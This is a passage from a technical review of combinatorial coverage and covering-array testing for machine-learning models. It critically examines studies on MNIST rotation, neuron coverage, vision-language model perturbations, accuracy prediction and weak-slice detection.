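where the vertical bars mean "the number of combinations in". The six factors of the support assistant allow 134 pairs. If last year's messages contain 107 of them, their pairwise coverage is 107/134, or about 0.80, and the other 27 pairs are a list of messages to collect or write. The 12 rows of the assistant's covering array reach 1.0. Fifty thousand real messages may not, because most of them repeat the same common pairs.

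Coverage depends on how the tester defines the values. If the tester merges "few" and "many" typing errors into one value, there are fewer possible pairs, so coverage usually rises even though the messages haven't changed. A pair also counts as covered whether one message contains it or 5,000 do.

A developer often cares less about every possible combination than about the ones that the model will meet in use. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure that compares two data sets. If *T* is the set of combinations in the target data, where the model will work, and *S* is the set of combinations in its training data, then

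set-difference coverage = |*T* − *S*| / |*T*|

where *T* − *S* means the combinations that are in *T* but not in *S*. Suppose the target data contain 200 pairs and the training data lack 30 of them. The result is 30/200, or 0.15. A result of 0 means that the training data contain every pair in the target data, and 1 means that they contain none. The tester doesn't need to work out which combinations are impossible, because the formula uses only combinations that occur in one data set or the other.

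The order of the two sets matters. If the training data contain 400 pairs, 170 of which also appear in the target data, then 230/400, or 0.575, of the training pairs are missing from the target data. In the best-known experiment, this reversed measure tracked accuracy better than the original measure, which is 0.15 in this example. That is surprising, because the original measures how much of the target data is new to the model.

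### An experiment with rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They took 1,000 pictures of each digit and made rotated copies at six angles. They described each picture by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop (as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do), its average brightness (in four classes) and its region of latent space. To define the regions, they trained an autoencoder on the upright pictures, reduced its latent space to two dimensions and divided the result into 25 squares.

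Each picture therefore contains six pairs. The team trained a network on 9,000 upright pictures and tested it on 10,000 pictures at each angle. In the table, a "new" pair is one that appears in none of the upright pictures.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated pictures | Rotated pairs that are new | Pictures with a new pair | Accuracy on pictures with a new pair | Accuracy on the other pictures |
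|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 17% | 18% | 49% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 9% | 24% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 32% | 9% | 21% |

The share of rotated pairs that are new, |*T* − *S*| / |*T*|, hardly changes between 15° and 90° of rotation, while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The reversed measure rises steadily as accuracy falls, which Cody and colleagues report as a correlation between coverage and error.

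The counts in the table suggest that the expected measure, set-difference coverage, failed because it gives a pair the same weight however often it occurs. About the same share of pairs is new at 15° and at 90°, but the new pairs occur in 2% of the pictures at 15° and in 32% at 90°. The share of pictures that contain a new pair rises at every step, so a tester who wants to predict errors should probably count affected inputs as well as missing combinations.

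The correlation is also weak evidence for coverage in general. It rests on seven points from a single kind of change, rotation, and any quantity that grows with the angle would show the same pattern. It vanished when the team left out the latent-space region. Brightness and closed loops hardly change when a picture is rotated, and 400 of the 458 pairs that the four factors allow involve the region. Two of the factors also depend on knowing the digit, so a team with unlabelled target data could not calculate this version of the measure.

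Coverage was better at identifying difficult pictures. At every angle, the network was less accurate on pictures with a new pair, and at angles up to 60° the gap was 15 to 31 percentage points. The combination of factors seems to matter here. When the team instead set aside every picture from any region that contained a new pair, the gap shrank, and at 75° and 90° it reversed.

The last column shows that, at 90°, the network misread 79% of the pictures whose pairs all occur in its training data. Rotation was not one of the four factors, which are coarse and leave out most of what determines whether a network can read a digit. Counting pairs can therefore identify definite gaps in the data, but it cannot show that the model handles the covered pairs correctly.

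### Choosing training data by coverage

The same team tried to use coverage to choose training data. They trained one network on 9,000 pictures rotated by 15°, and another on 12,000 pictures, 4,000 each at 0°, 15° and 30°. Both networks read 99% of held-out pictures at 15° correctly. The network trained on the mixed set read about 85% of 30,000 pictures at 30°, 45° and 60° correctly, and the other read about 73%. There were 232 pictures containing a pair absent from the mixed training set, compared with 1,337 for the single-angle set.

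Cody and colleagues conclude that training sets built for coverage make a network more robust. But the mixed set was a third larger and included one of the test angles. Since each angle had only 10,000 pictures, the test apparently contained the 4,000 pictures at 30° used to train the network. To isolate the effect of coverage, they would have needed two training sets with the same size and angles but different coverage.

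They then fine-tuned the upright network, continuing its training on a small amount of new data from 60°, 75° or 90°. Fine-tuning it only on pictures with new pairs brought no improvement. Mixing 50 or 100 such pictures into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Adding pictures from the latent-space regions where new pairs occur did help, whether or not the individual pictures had a new pair. A plausible explanation is that the pictures with new pairs were odd, and a network learns little about ordinary digits at 60° from the oddest examples.

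Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, tested a related idea on six public data sets of 414 to 28,066 records each. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, to get the most useful labels from a limited budget. The team scored each unlabelled record by the combinations in it that the labelled data lacked, from single values up to six-way combinations. Each missing *t*-way combination counted 1/*t*, which gave smaller combinations more weight. They added records in batches of 25 or 100 and measured how quickly a simple classifier, a random forest, improved.

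Choosing records by coverage alone did worse than choosing them at random on four of the six data sets. Multiplying the coverage score by the classifier's uncertainty about each record worked better, beating random choice on five of the six. Query by committee, an established method that picks records on which several models are jointly uncertain, was the best method on three data sets, and the combined score was the best on one.

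The combined score had a clearer advantage when the team reused the labels to train a different kind of model. In eight cases, the new model was at least 5% better than the random forest. In all eight, labels chosen by coverage and uncertainty together gave results 0.09% to 6.3% better than labels chosen at random, while labels chosen by uncertainty alone gave worse results than random ones, presumably because they suited only the model whose uncertainty was used to choose them. Some of the gains are tiny, and each is an average of only three runs, but coverage still seems a useful safeguard for labels that will be reused to train other models.

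### Does coverage anticipate a classifier's errors?

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for a link between coverage and error outside MNIST. They trained three kinds of simple classifier on ten random splits of each of six public data sets on subjects such as wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. They then separated the test records that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated the share of two-, three- and four-way training combinations missing from each group. They took a large difference between the groups to mean that coverage was good at anticipating errors.

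They also tested whether the difference grew after metric learning, which transforms the data so that records from different classes lie further apart. Across 18 comparisons (six data sets at three strengths each), the best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in ten, left it about the same in five and reduced it in the three that used the rice data.

This result is less useful than it sounds because the metric-learning methods learned from all the data, including the test records' labels, which a developer would not have in practice. Cody and Freeman also picked the best of the three methods separately for each comparison, which favours metric learning.

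A bigger problem is that the groups differ in size. A good classifier gets few records wrong, and a small group of records contains fewer combinations than a large one. In the breast-cancer data, a classifier that is right 90% of the time misjudges about 11 of 114 test patients. Each patient's record has ten features and so 210 four-way combinations. The 11 misjudged records can contain at most 2,310 combinations, and the other 103 up to 21,630. The smaller group is bound to lack more of the training combinations, even if the classifier's errors are entirely random.

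The reported results fit this explanation. The difference between the groups was larger for more accurate classifiers, whose groups are also more unequal in size. It was close to zero only for a decision tree that was right 48% of the time on the yeast data, so its two groups were almost equal in size. The team would need to compare groups of equal size to tell whether coverage predicts errors.

These studies share several authors, most of them at Virginia Tech. An overview by Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024), from Virginia Tech and NIST, describes possible uses of combinatorial coverage at every stage of a machine-learning system's life. The evidence so far supports the more modest uses, such as listing what a data set lacks and identifying unfamiliar inputs. Testers still have to measure errors to predict an error rate.

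### Combinations inside a network

Other researchers have counted combinations inside the network instead of in its data. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each calculating a number from those in the layer before. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, meaning that it raises their output above a chosen threshold. This was modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, which is little use for a neural network because almost any input runs the same lines. Different inputs activate different neurons, and in the *DeepXplore* experiments the 10,000 MNIST test pictures activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

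*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended this to combinations in a tool called DeepCT. The tool treats each neuron as a factor with two values, on (1) and off (0), and counts the *t*-way combinations that occur within a layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons and four tests put them in the states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. There are six pairs of neurons with four possible joint states each, which makes 24 combinations. The tests cover 20 of them, because neurons 1 and 3 always have the same value, and so do neurons 2 and 4. Ma and colleagues call this share, 20/24 or 83%, dense coverage. Their sparse coverage is the share of pairs for which all four joint states occur, here 4/6 or 67%.

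In an ordinary covering array the tester sets the factors directly, but neurons can't be switched on that way, so DeepCT searches for an input that produces the missing combination. It uses a mathematical solver to find the smallest change to the pixels of an existing picture that will do this.

Ma and colleagues tested two small networks trained on MNIST. They made 10,000 random small changes to each of 1,000 test pictures, which produced a wrong answer for 194 pictures on one network and 178 on the other. They then ran DeepCT on 50 of the pictures for which random changes had caused no errors. On both networks, it found an altered version of every one of the 50 that the network misclassified. By the last layer, about 10% of the tests DeepCT generated caused errors.

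This shows that DeepCT is better than random noise, but not that coverage is the reason. A solver that pushes a picture across one internal boundary after another explores much further than random changes do. A fairer comparison is with gradient-based methods, which calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer and then change the pixels to cause an error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated an earlier comparison by Yan and colleagues and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. It also found that retraining a network on the failures from gradient-based methods did not repair the failures that coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches evidently find different defects, so a tester may have a reason to use both.

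DeepCT is also hard to use on large networks because it requires so much computation. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. Ma and colleagues doubted that their solver would handle networks of practical size, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the computation needed for large models as a drawback. The largest recent study of neuron coverage in language models left out DeepCT's measure for the same reason, so it provides no evidence of how well neuron combinations would work there.

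### The dispute over neuron coverage

Critics soon argued that neuron coverage can be high even when the tests are poor. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, describes an experiment in which 25 random MNIST pictures activated nearly all of a network's neurons yet missed several kinds of wrong behaviour. The percentage depends heavily on the network and the threshold, which may explain why *DeepXplore* reports only 58% to 84% for 10,000 pictures. In later measurements on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, the same inputs activated 97% of the neurons with a threshold of 0.25 and 37% with a threshold of 0.75.

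In 2019, Li and colleagues reported that the number of natural inputs a network misclassifies did not correlate with the neuron coverage of the test set. Cody and colleagues' MNIST experiment counted features of the images and did not examine the classifier's internal activity, so it does not refute the claim about neurons, although they present it as a refutation. They concede that Li and colleagues' criticism may hold for DeepCT.

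The Llama 2 figures come from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven coverage measures on language models. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either slightly altered inputs that the model still got right or altered inputs that it now got wrong. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left a model's answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, though they should have added much more if coverage responded to errors. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from adding new text of any kind.

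Coverage was somewhat useful for generating tests. Random rewording produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts, and keeping the rewordings that raised any of three coverage measures produced 2,045. Neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, no real improvement over random rewording. Ren and colleagues used only open models, released between 2018 and 2023, because a tester has to read the activations, which most users of a commercial model cannot do.

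Ren and colleagues found that coverage worked better for identifying varied test sets. In 44 of 56 cases, it ranked a set of distinct texts above sets made up of many small variations on a few texts. They took the test design from Yuan and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed neural coverage, a measure based on how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the measure and the design. They object that adding tests can lower neural coverage, among other faults. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance, a measure of spread, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. With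 the tests at ±5 first, the value ends at 62.5, and with those at ±10 first it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of photographs, the value varied by up to 10.4%. Neural coverage also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. DeepCT's measures avoid these faults, because a combination stays covered whatever tests follow, and the total number of combinations is fixed.

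Kim and colleagues also object more broadly that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties. A test set of only extreme cases may find many faults but cover little, just as one failing test of an ordinary program runs only a few lines. They checked this on 101 deliberately faulty copies of a network. The original test pictures detected 44 of the faulty copies. Slightly altered pictures that had not changed the original network's answer detected 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such pictures make a weaker test. Kim and colleagues also showed that variations on 100 well-chosen pictures can preserve most of the diversity of a full test set. This weakens the favourable result for diversity in Ren's study, which relies on the assumption that a set built from such variations is less diverse.

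An untested combination of neurons is a gap, but a tester can rarely say what it corresponds to or whether it matters. Gaps in named conditions are easier to act on, so several methods count combinations outside the tested network. For models that attach several labels to one picture, the 2025 survey describes LV-CIT, a method that covers every *t*-way combination of label values, such as a dog being present and a bicycle absent. Input domain coverage counts combinations of latent features of the inputs, and Kim and colleagues describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. *M$^3$-Test* compares test suites by the failures they expose on requests that the model otherwise answers correctly, rather than by coverage alone.

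## Do covering arrays find the failures of trained models?

A covering array is worth using on a trained model if it finds more failures than the same number of tests chosen in some other way. Few researchers have made that comparison. In the most complete comparison, pairwise arrays found more failures than random tests did, but fewer than tests that combined the strongest perturbations, and far fewer than tests chosen from the past failures of other models.

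### Why the interaction rule might not carry over

The case for covering arrays in ordinary software is strong. The interaction rule supports it. Qin and colleagues also compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source programs and found that a suite's combinatorial coverage predicts how many faults it detects.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) applies the interaction rule directly to neural networks. It cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures, and calls covering arrays a good fit for testing the networks that detect objects around a car. But those studies counted failures in ordinary software, where a faulty combination causes a failure every time, while in a trained model it usually only makes failure more likely.

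A trained model can also fail on a combination of factors that don't interact. Such a model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, blurring the picture cuts that lead by 6, and misspelling the question cuts it by 5. Either change alone leaves the right answer ahead, but together they put it 1 point behind because the two losses add up, even though nothing in the model links blur to spelling.

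*VLTest* (2026) measured how common this is in models that process pictures and text together, using 84,768 failures that appeared only when both the picture and the text had changed. In 83.5% of them, adding the losses from each change alone was enough to predict the failure. In the other 16.5%, the sum still favoured a right answer, so the two changes must have made each other worse. These failures came from a search designed to find them, so the shares may differ in ordinary use.

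When losses add up, the number of factors needed to cause a failure depends on how much each one lowers the score. In the example, a blur that lowers the score by 11 points is enough by itself, while changes that lower it by 3 points each cause a failure only when four of them occur together. The tester can therefore change how many factors are needed by choosing different values, whereas a faulty condition in a program has a fixed number of variables.

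Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, looked for combinations that do a lot of damage while leaving the input close to the original. They tested small models on photographs, pairs of questions and two sets of programming exercises. Each input could have up to four perturbations at five levels of severity, which allows 1,296 combinations, and they ran them all. They then kept each combination that no other combination matched or beat on both damage and closeness to the original. They did this with two measures of closeness per benchmark, which gave eight lists with 170 entries in total:

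| Perturbations at once | Entries on the eight lists | Share of entries | Share of all 1,296 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 62 | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 56 | 33% | 39% |
| 4 | 22 | 13% | 48% |

Small combinations are heavily overrepresented on the lists, which resembles the interaction rule. But 46% of the entries involve three or four perturbations, so testing at most two at a time would miss nearly half of the combinations that a developer would most want to see.

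### An experiment that ran every combination

A researcher can only learn what a short test suite misses by running the long one as well. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about pictures, using 1,500 questions about 1,065 pictures from three public collections. They altered each picture in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and the wording of each question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, letters that a text scanner might confuse, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each kind of change had four levels of strength.

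This gives 20 altered versions of each picture, 20 of each question, and 20 × 20 = 400 versions in which both are altered. Including the original, each question has 441 tests. Four open models answered all of them, giving 2,646,000 answers in total. The edits to the questions never changed numbers, negations or question words, and two people who checked 300 altered questions found that every one kept its meaning. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a reference answer and was short and direct. A program accepted exact matches, and a small language model judged the rest.

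In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained scanner errors, but it answered "brown" when both changes were present. It passed all 40 single tests on this question and all 25 tests that combined a picture change and a text change at full strength. It failed only four of the 400 joint tests.

| Model | Right on the original questions | Questions that passed all 40 single tests | Of these, failed at least one joint test | Joint answers that were wrong for these questions |
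|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41% | 145 | 61% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% | 550 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71% | 540 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76% | 658 | 26% | 0.4% |

The last two columns describe the same failures. Qwen2.5-VL got only one joint answer in 200 wrong, but its 1,111 wrong answers were spread over 155 of the 540 questions. On average, the model failed about seven of the 400 joint tests for each affected question.

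These results partly agree with the interaction rule. Qwen2.5-VL answered 1,072 of the original questions correctly. Changing only the picture or only the text made it fail on 532 of them, and changing both made it fail on another 155. A single change was therefore enough to cause 77% of these failures, compared with 74% for Qwen3-VL.

A bad combination causes failures less reliably in trained models than in ordinary software. Blur with neighbouring-key errors was the most damaging pair for both Qwen models, but where neither change alone caused a failure, the pair caused one in only 4.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL. A single test that contains the worst pair will therefore usually pass.

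### Measuring what a short suite misses

Wan and Wang use two measures to compare a short suite with the full set of 400 joint tests. They start from the questions that passed the original test and all 40 single tests, and call a question affected if it fails at least one joint test.

discovery = affected questions that the short suite catches / all affected questions

residual failure = accepted questions that fail some other joint test / all accepted questions

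A short suite of 25 joint tests pairs each kind of picture change with each kind of text change, both at full strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, it caught 92 of the 155 affected questions, a discovery rate of 59%. The other 448 of the 540 questions were accepted, meaning they passed every test in the suite, but 63 of them failed tests outside it, a residual failure rate of 14%. For Qwen3-VL, the residual failure rate was 11%.

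Discovery measures how well a test suite finds failures. Residual failure is the chance that a question that passed every test still has a failure nearby, which is what someone approving a model needs to know. It depends on the model as well as the suite. The same 25 tests left a residual failure of 9% for LLaVA and 42% for BLIP-2.

Using more tests helped only moderately. A suite of 100 joint tests, in which the picture and the text had the same strength level, still missed 8% of the failures for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL. Many of the missed failures occurred at combinations slightly weaker than the strongest. Tests with the picture at level 4 and the text at level 3 caught more than half of the questions that the 25 strongest tests had missed for Qwen2.5-VL. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each level separately. A question has more misspelt words at level 4 than at level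 3, but they may be different words, and the misspelling that causes the failure may occur only in the milder version.

### Are the failures real?

With only seven failures in 400 tests, random variation or judging errors could produce much of this result. Wan and Wang therefore reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of passed joint tests on the same questions. About 90% of the failures recurred. Among the passed tests, 0.3% failed the second time for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. At least 94% of the affected questions failed again on one or more tests.

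They also manually reviewed 71 failures from questions that counted as affected because of a single wrong answer. They confirmed 57 (80%) after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. These were the weakest cases, so the confirmed share of all failures would probably be higher.

The checks show that most of the recorded failures are real, but not that the count is complete. If 0.3% to 0.6% of passed tests fail on a second run, an affected question with about 393 passed joint tests would gain one to three new failures on each rerun. That failure rate rests on only ten changed answers, and the passed tests came from questions already known to be fragile. Wan and Wang did not repeat the full grid, so they cannot tell how many questions that looked safe would fail on another run.

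The share of affected questions also depends on the choice of changes. With three kinds of picture change and three of text change instead of five of each, it fell from 29% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 26% to 15% for Qwen3-VL. More kinds of change would probably have raised the 29% figure. Wan and Wang also note that the models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, that larger ones may behave differently, and that the study left out datasets of pictures containing text to be read. The judge was also a Qwen model, although the results hardly changed when it stopped marking answers down for their format.

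### Arrays against other ways of choosing 25 tests

Because all 400 joint answers were on record, Wan and Wang could replay any selection of tests without running the models again. They compared four ways to spend 25 joint tests per question:

- Random selection gives every joint test the same chance.
- A pairwise array treats the kind and the strength of each change as four factors. It needs 25 rows, because five kinds of picture change and five kinds of text change make 25 pairs. The figures are averages over 64 different arrays.
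- Strongest-first order begins with both changes at full strength and works down.
- A learned order begins with the combinations that most often made the other three models fail, on different pictures.

The table shows the share of affected questions that each method caught.

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
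| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Strongest-first order beat the best of the 64 arrays for every model. A 25-row array and the 25 strongest tests both include each pair of kinds exactly once, so they differ only in strength. The array does worse because it must also pair every strength of one change with every strength of the other, so most of its rows test mild changes. At most four of its 25 rows have both changes at full strength. If the effects mostly add up, as they did in *VLTest*, the mild rows are the least likely to fail.

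The array's strength is also too low for these failures. A failure in this experiment typically depends on four factors, the kind and strength of each of the two changes, and on the question itself. An array that covered all four-way combinations would be the full set of 400 tests.

Random selection did worse than the average array for all four models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence for covering arrays on trained models, but part of the gap may come from how Wan and Wang handled duplicate tests. A mild typing-error setting sometimes leaves a short question unchanged, and they replaced the resulting duplicates with the strongest combinations not yet used, which gave the arrays some of the benefit of strongest-first order. Discovery also varied by array, from 41% to 61% for Qwen2.5-VL, where the worst array did slightly worse than random selection.

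The learned order did best because different models tend to fail on the same combinations. With ten tests per question, it caught about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, while strongest-first order caught about 30%. By 200 tests, the methods performed almost equally well. The advantage over strongest-first was clear for both Qwen models but could have been due to chance for BLIP-2. Each Qwen model's order was also learned partly from the other's results. Collecting the past results that the method requires would have taken 327,000 to 420,000 answers from the other models, so it mainly suits a team that has already tested earlier models in full.

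Past results can help testers decide where to look, but a new model still has to be tested. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 441 tests on each of 385 questions. The newer and more accurate Qwen3-VL failed at least one test on 78 of those questions, or 20%.

Covering arrays should do better when a factor's values have no order of severity and a bad combination fails most of the time. Suppose the shop's support assistant replies in English whenever a customer writes in Polish and the order tool is down. Strongest-first order cannot rank Polish against German, and earlier models may not have had this fault. A pairwise array always includes the combination, and a few messages would be enough to expose the fault. The *M3-Test* experiment could not show this advantage because its conditions were ordered by strength and no pair of them failed reliably.

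### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

*TestifAI*, by the same team as *TESTNAV*, uses the results of all tests with one or two perturbations to predict a model's accuracy under three or four. The robustness score of a combination is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under that combination. If the score is 0.9 under blur, 0.8 under low contrast and 0.7 under a change of scale, and the three act independently, the predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two and 0.504 for all three.

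Testers can check independence by running the pairs. For each pair they compare the observed score with the product, and add up

(observed − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / *N*)

where *N* is the number of inputs. If the perturbations are independent, the total follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for judging whether differences are larger than chance would produce. With 1,000 inputs, a prediction of 0.72 and an observed score of 0.68, one pair contributes 7.9. A value above 3.84 for a single pair would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the tester would reject independence.

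The product rule is accurate only for a model that is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs. The object detector in the *TestifAI* experiments scored 82.2% on ordinary driving pictures. Two harmless perturbations would each leave its score at 82.2%, but the rule would predict 67.6% for the two combined. Testers can avoid this error by applying the rule only to inputs that the model gets right before any change.

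The main method, which does not assume independence, trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the results of all tests with up to two perturbations. Three perturbations, each either absent or at one of five levels, give 216 combinations. Of these, 91 involve at most two perturbations, and the forest predicts the results of the other 125.

The team tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions, and ran every combination to check the predictions. The average error over broad groups of tests was under 7%, and more than 90% of the predictions for single combinations were within 10 percentage points of the true score. The largest error for a group was about 11 points, where all three perturbations were severe and the forest had been trained on none of the group's tests.

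Skipping the 125 larger combinations saves 58% of the computation. The team also stopped each test once its running score had settled, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks. Training the forest on one- and two-perturbation tests gave better predictions than training it on the same number of randomly picked tests. This suggests that a weaker form of the interaction rule holds for these models, in which pairs contain most of the information about average accuracy under larger combinations. The method can still go wrong when three perturbations interact in a way that no pair reveals, and the team suggests running a few three-way tests if that seems likely.

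### An average is not a list of failing requests

*TestifAI* and *M3-Test* seem to disagree about small combinations because they measure different things. *TestifAI* predicts how many inputs a model will get right, while *M3-Test* looks for the inputs it will get wrong. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 69.4% of single tests and 67.3% of joint tests. A prediction that is off by a few points could miss this two-point gap and the 155 affected questions.

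Wan and Wang give an example with four requests, A to D. When only the picture changes, the model gets A and B right. When only the text changes, it gets A and C right. When both change, it might get A and C right, or B and C. It scores 50% either way, so a prediction of the average score cannot distinguish the two outcomes. In the second, however, the model fails on A, the only request it had handled under both single changes.

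A predicted average is enough to choose between two traffic-sign models or to estimate how much fog and glare will reduce accuracy. But a bank that has approved a particular set of customer requests needs to run the joint tests on those requests.

### Comparisons with random tests elsewhere

Other studies offer little support for arrays over random tests. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), mostly from the car maker BMW, tested six language models with requests for harmful content, and two in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants. Their factors included politeness, slang, missing words and words replaced by others that sound the same. They compared random selection, an array covering four-way combinations, and a guided search that recombines the feature values of the messages with the worst results.

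In the tests with harmful requests, the four-way array and random selection found roughly the same number of failures, and the failures were almost equally varied. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures, and the share of groups each of the two methods reached differed by at most two percentage points in all ten comparisons. The guided search found about 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, though its failures were less varied on several of the weaker models.

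The size of that advantage is uncertain because the language model that decided what counted as a failure was far from perfect. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 for harmful content and 0.71 for the in-car assistants, where 1 is perfect. A search guided by the model's scores will also collect tests that the model wrongly marked as failures. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the array and random selection, because neither method uses the scores to choose the next test.

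Guided search can also require many tests. The search by Arif and colleagues found the damaging combinations earlier than random order in all eight comparisons, but simpler searches did better in five, and finding them all still required running 36% to 89% of all combinations.

The result that comes closest to favouring arrays is from an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which six orders of the answer options exposed most of the questions that all 23 showed to be unstable. They argue that random reordering would mostly test the position of the chosen option and neglect the order of the others, but they did not compare their six orders with six random ones. Six different orders picked at random would contain about 71% of the possible three-option arrangements, so the advantage of the array may be small.

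Even in ordinary software, covering arrays can be expected to have only a modest advantage over random tests. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) found a difference of only 10% to 30% when the strength of the array equals the number of factors that trigger the failure. The difference shrinks when fewer factors trigger the failure, and the array may be no better when more are needed. Random tests already contain many of the combinations. For two factors with five values each, 25 random tests have a 64% chance of including any particular pair, and 100 random tests have a 98% chance.

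Covering arrays have even less advantage over random testing when the system is a trained model, because each row needs many inputs. Suppose the tester of the support assistant drew the six factor values at random for each of the 360 messages, instead of sending 30 messages for each of the 12 rows. Even the rarest pairs would appear about 30 times, and nearly every three-way combination would appear, which the 12 rows cannot achieve. The array is more useful when each new condition, such as a physical scene or a server configuration, is hard to set up but the tester can then easily run many inputs under it.

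## What have companies and library testers found with combinatorial tests?

Combinatorial tests have exposed definite bugs in the libraries that developers use to train models, but results for the trained models are less clear-cut. IBM wanted to find the records on which a classifier does badly, and Bosch wanted to find road scenes missing from its pictures. Neither company aimed to beat random tests.

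### Weak slices at IBM

In *Bridging the gap between ML solutions and their business requirements*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2019) argued that testers of machine-learning systems tend to focus on accuracy and neglect business requirements. They described those requirements as a combinatorial model of factors and their values, and matched the data to it. They then looked for weak slices, which are sets of records that share a combination of values and on which the machine-learning model does poorly, and tried to improve the model there. They applied the method to three real-world cases.

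*FreaAI* (2021), a later IBM paper, gives the example of a bank's text classifier that is very accurate overall but does badly on short descriptions from commercial accounts. With invented numbers, the results for 2,000 labelled records might look like this:

| Account type | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 582 of 600 right (97%) | 891 of 900 right (99%) |
| Commercial | 42 of 60 right (70%) | 412 of 420 right (98%) |
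| Charity | no records | 19 of 20 right (95%) |

The classifier is right on 97% of all records, 95% of those from commercial accounts and 95% of those with short descriptions. Its weakness on commercial accounts with short descriptions appears only when the tester checks the two factors together, as with the pedestrian detector on rainy nights.

The cell for short descriptions from charities is empty, so the bank doesn't know how the classifier handles them and has to collect some. More training examples may help with the weak cell, but if the short descriptions there don't contain enough information, the bank should ask for longer ones or have a person check the short ones.

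The bank's test depended on someone thinking of those two factors, but the tool described in *FreaAI* searches for weak slices automatically, using heuristics to find combinations of values that contain many of the classifier's mistakes. IBM's researchers ran it on seven public data sets. In one case the classifier was right 85% of the time overall but only 67% of the time in a slice defined by two factors, so its error rate there was more than twice the overall rate.

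A search through many small slices will turn up some bad ones by luck. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023), a follow-up, describes a safeguard against this. The tool keeps a slice only if there is less than a 1% chance that a random draw of the same number of records would contain so few right answers. If overall accuracy is 85%, the tool rejects a slice of six records with four right, since chance alone would produce a result that poor about 22% of the time. It keeps a slice of 60 records with 40 right, although the accuracy is the same.

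This safeguard becomes less reliable as a tool checks more slices. If a tool checked 5,000 slices of data for a classifier with no real weak spots, around 50 could be flagged by chance. Testers should confirm a weak slice on fresh records before paying for new training data.

The lists can also be too long to read, as the follow-up reports that a search may find several thousand slices, many of which overlap. It merges selected slices into a single "attention set" of records that the model is likely to get wrong, which a developer could then send to a person. At DeepTest (2021), a workshop on testing deep learning, the group also presented a method that uses weak slices to detect drift, which is a change over time in the data or in how well the model handles them.

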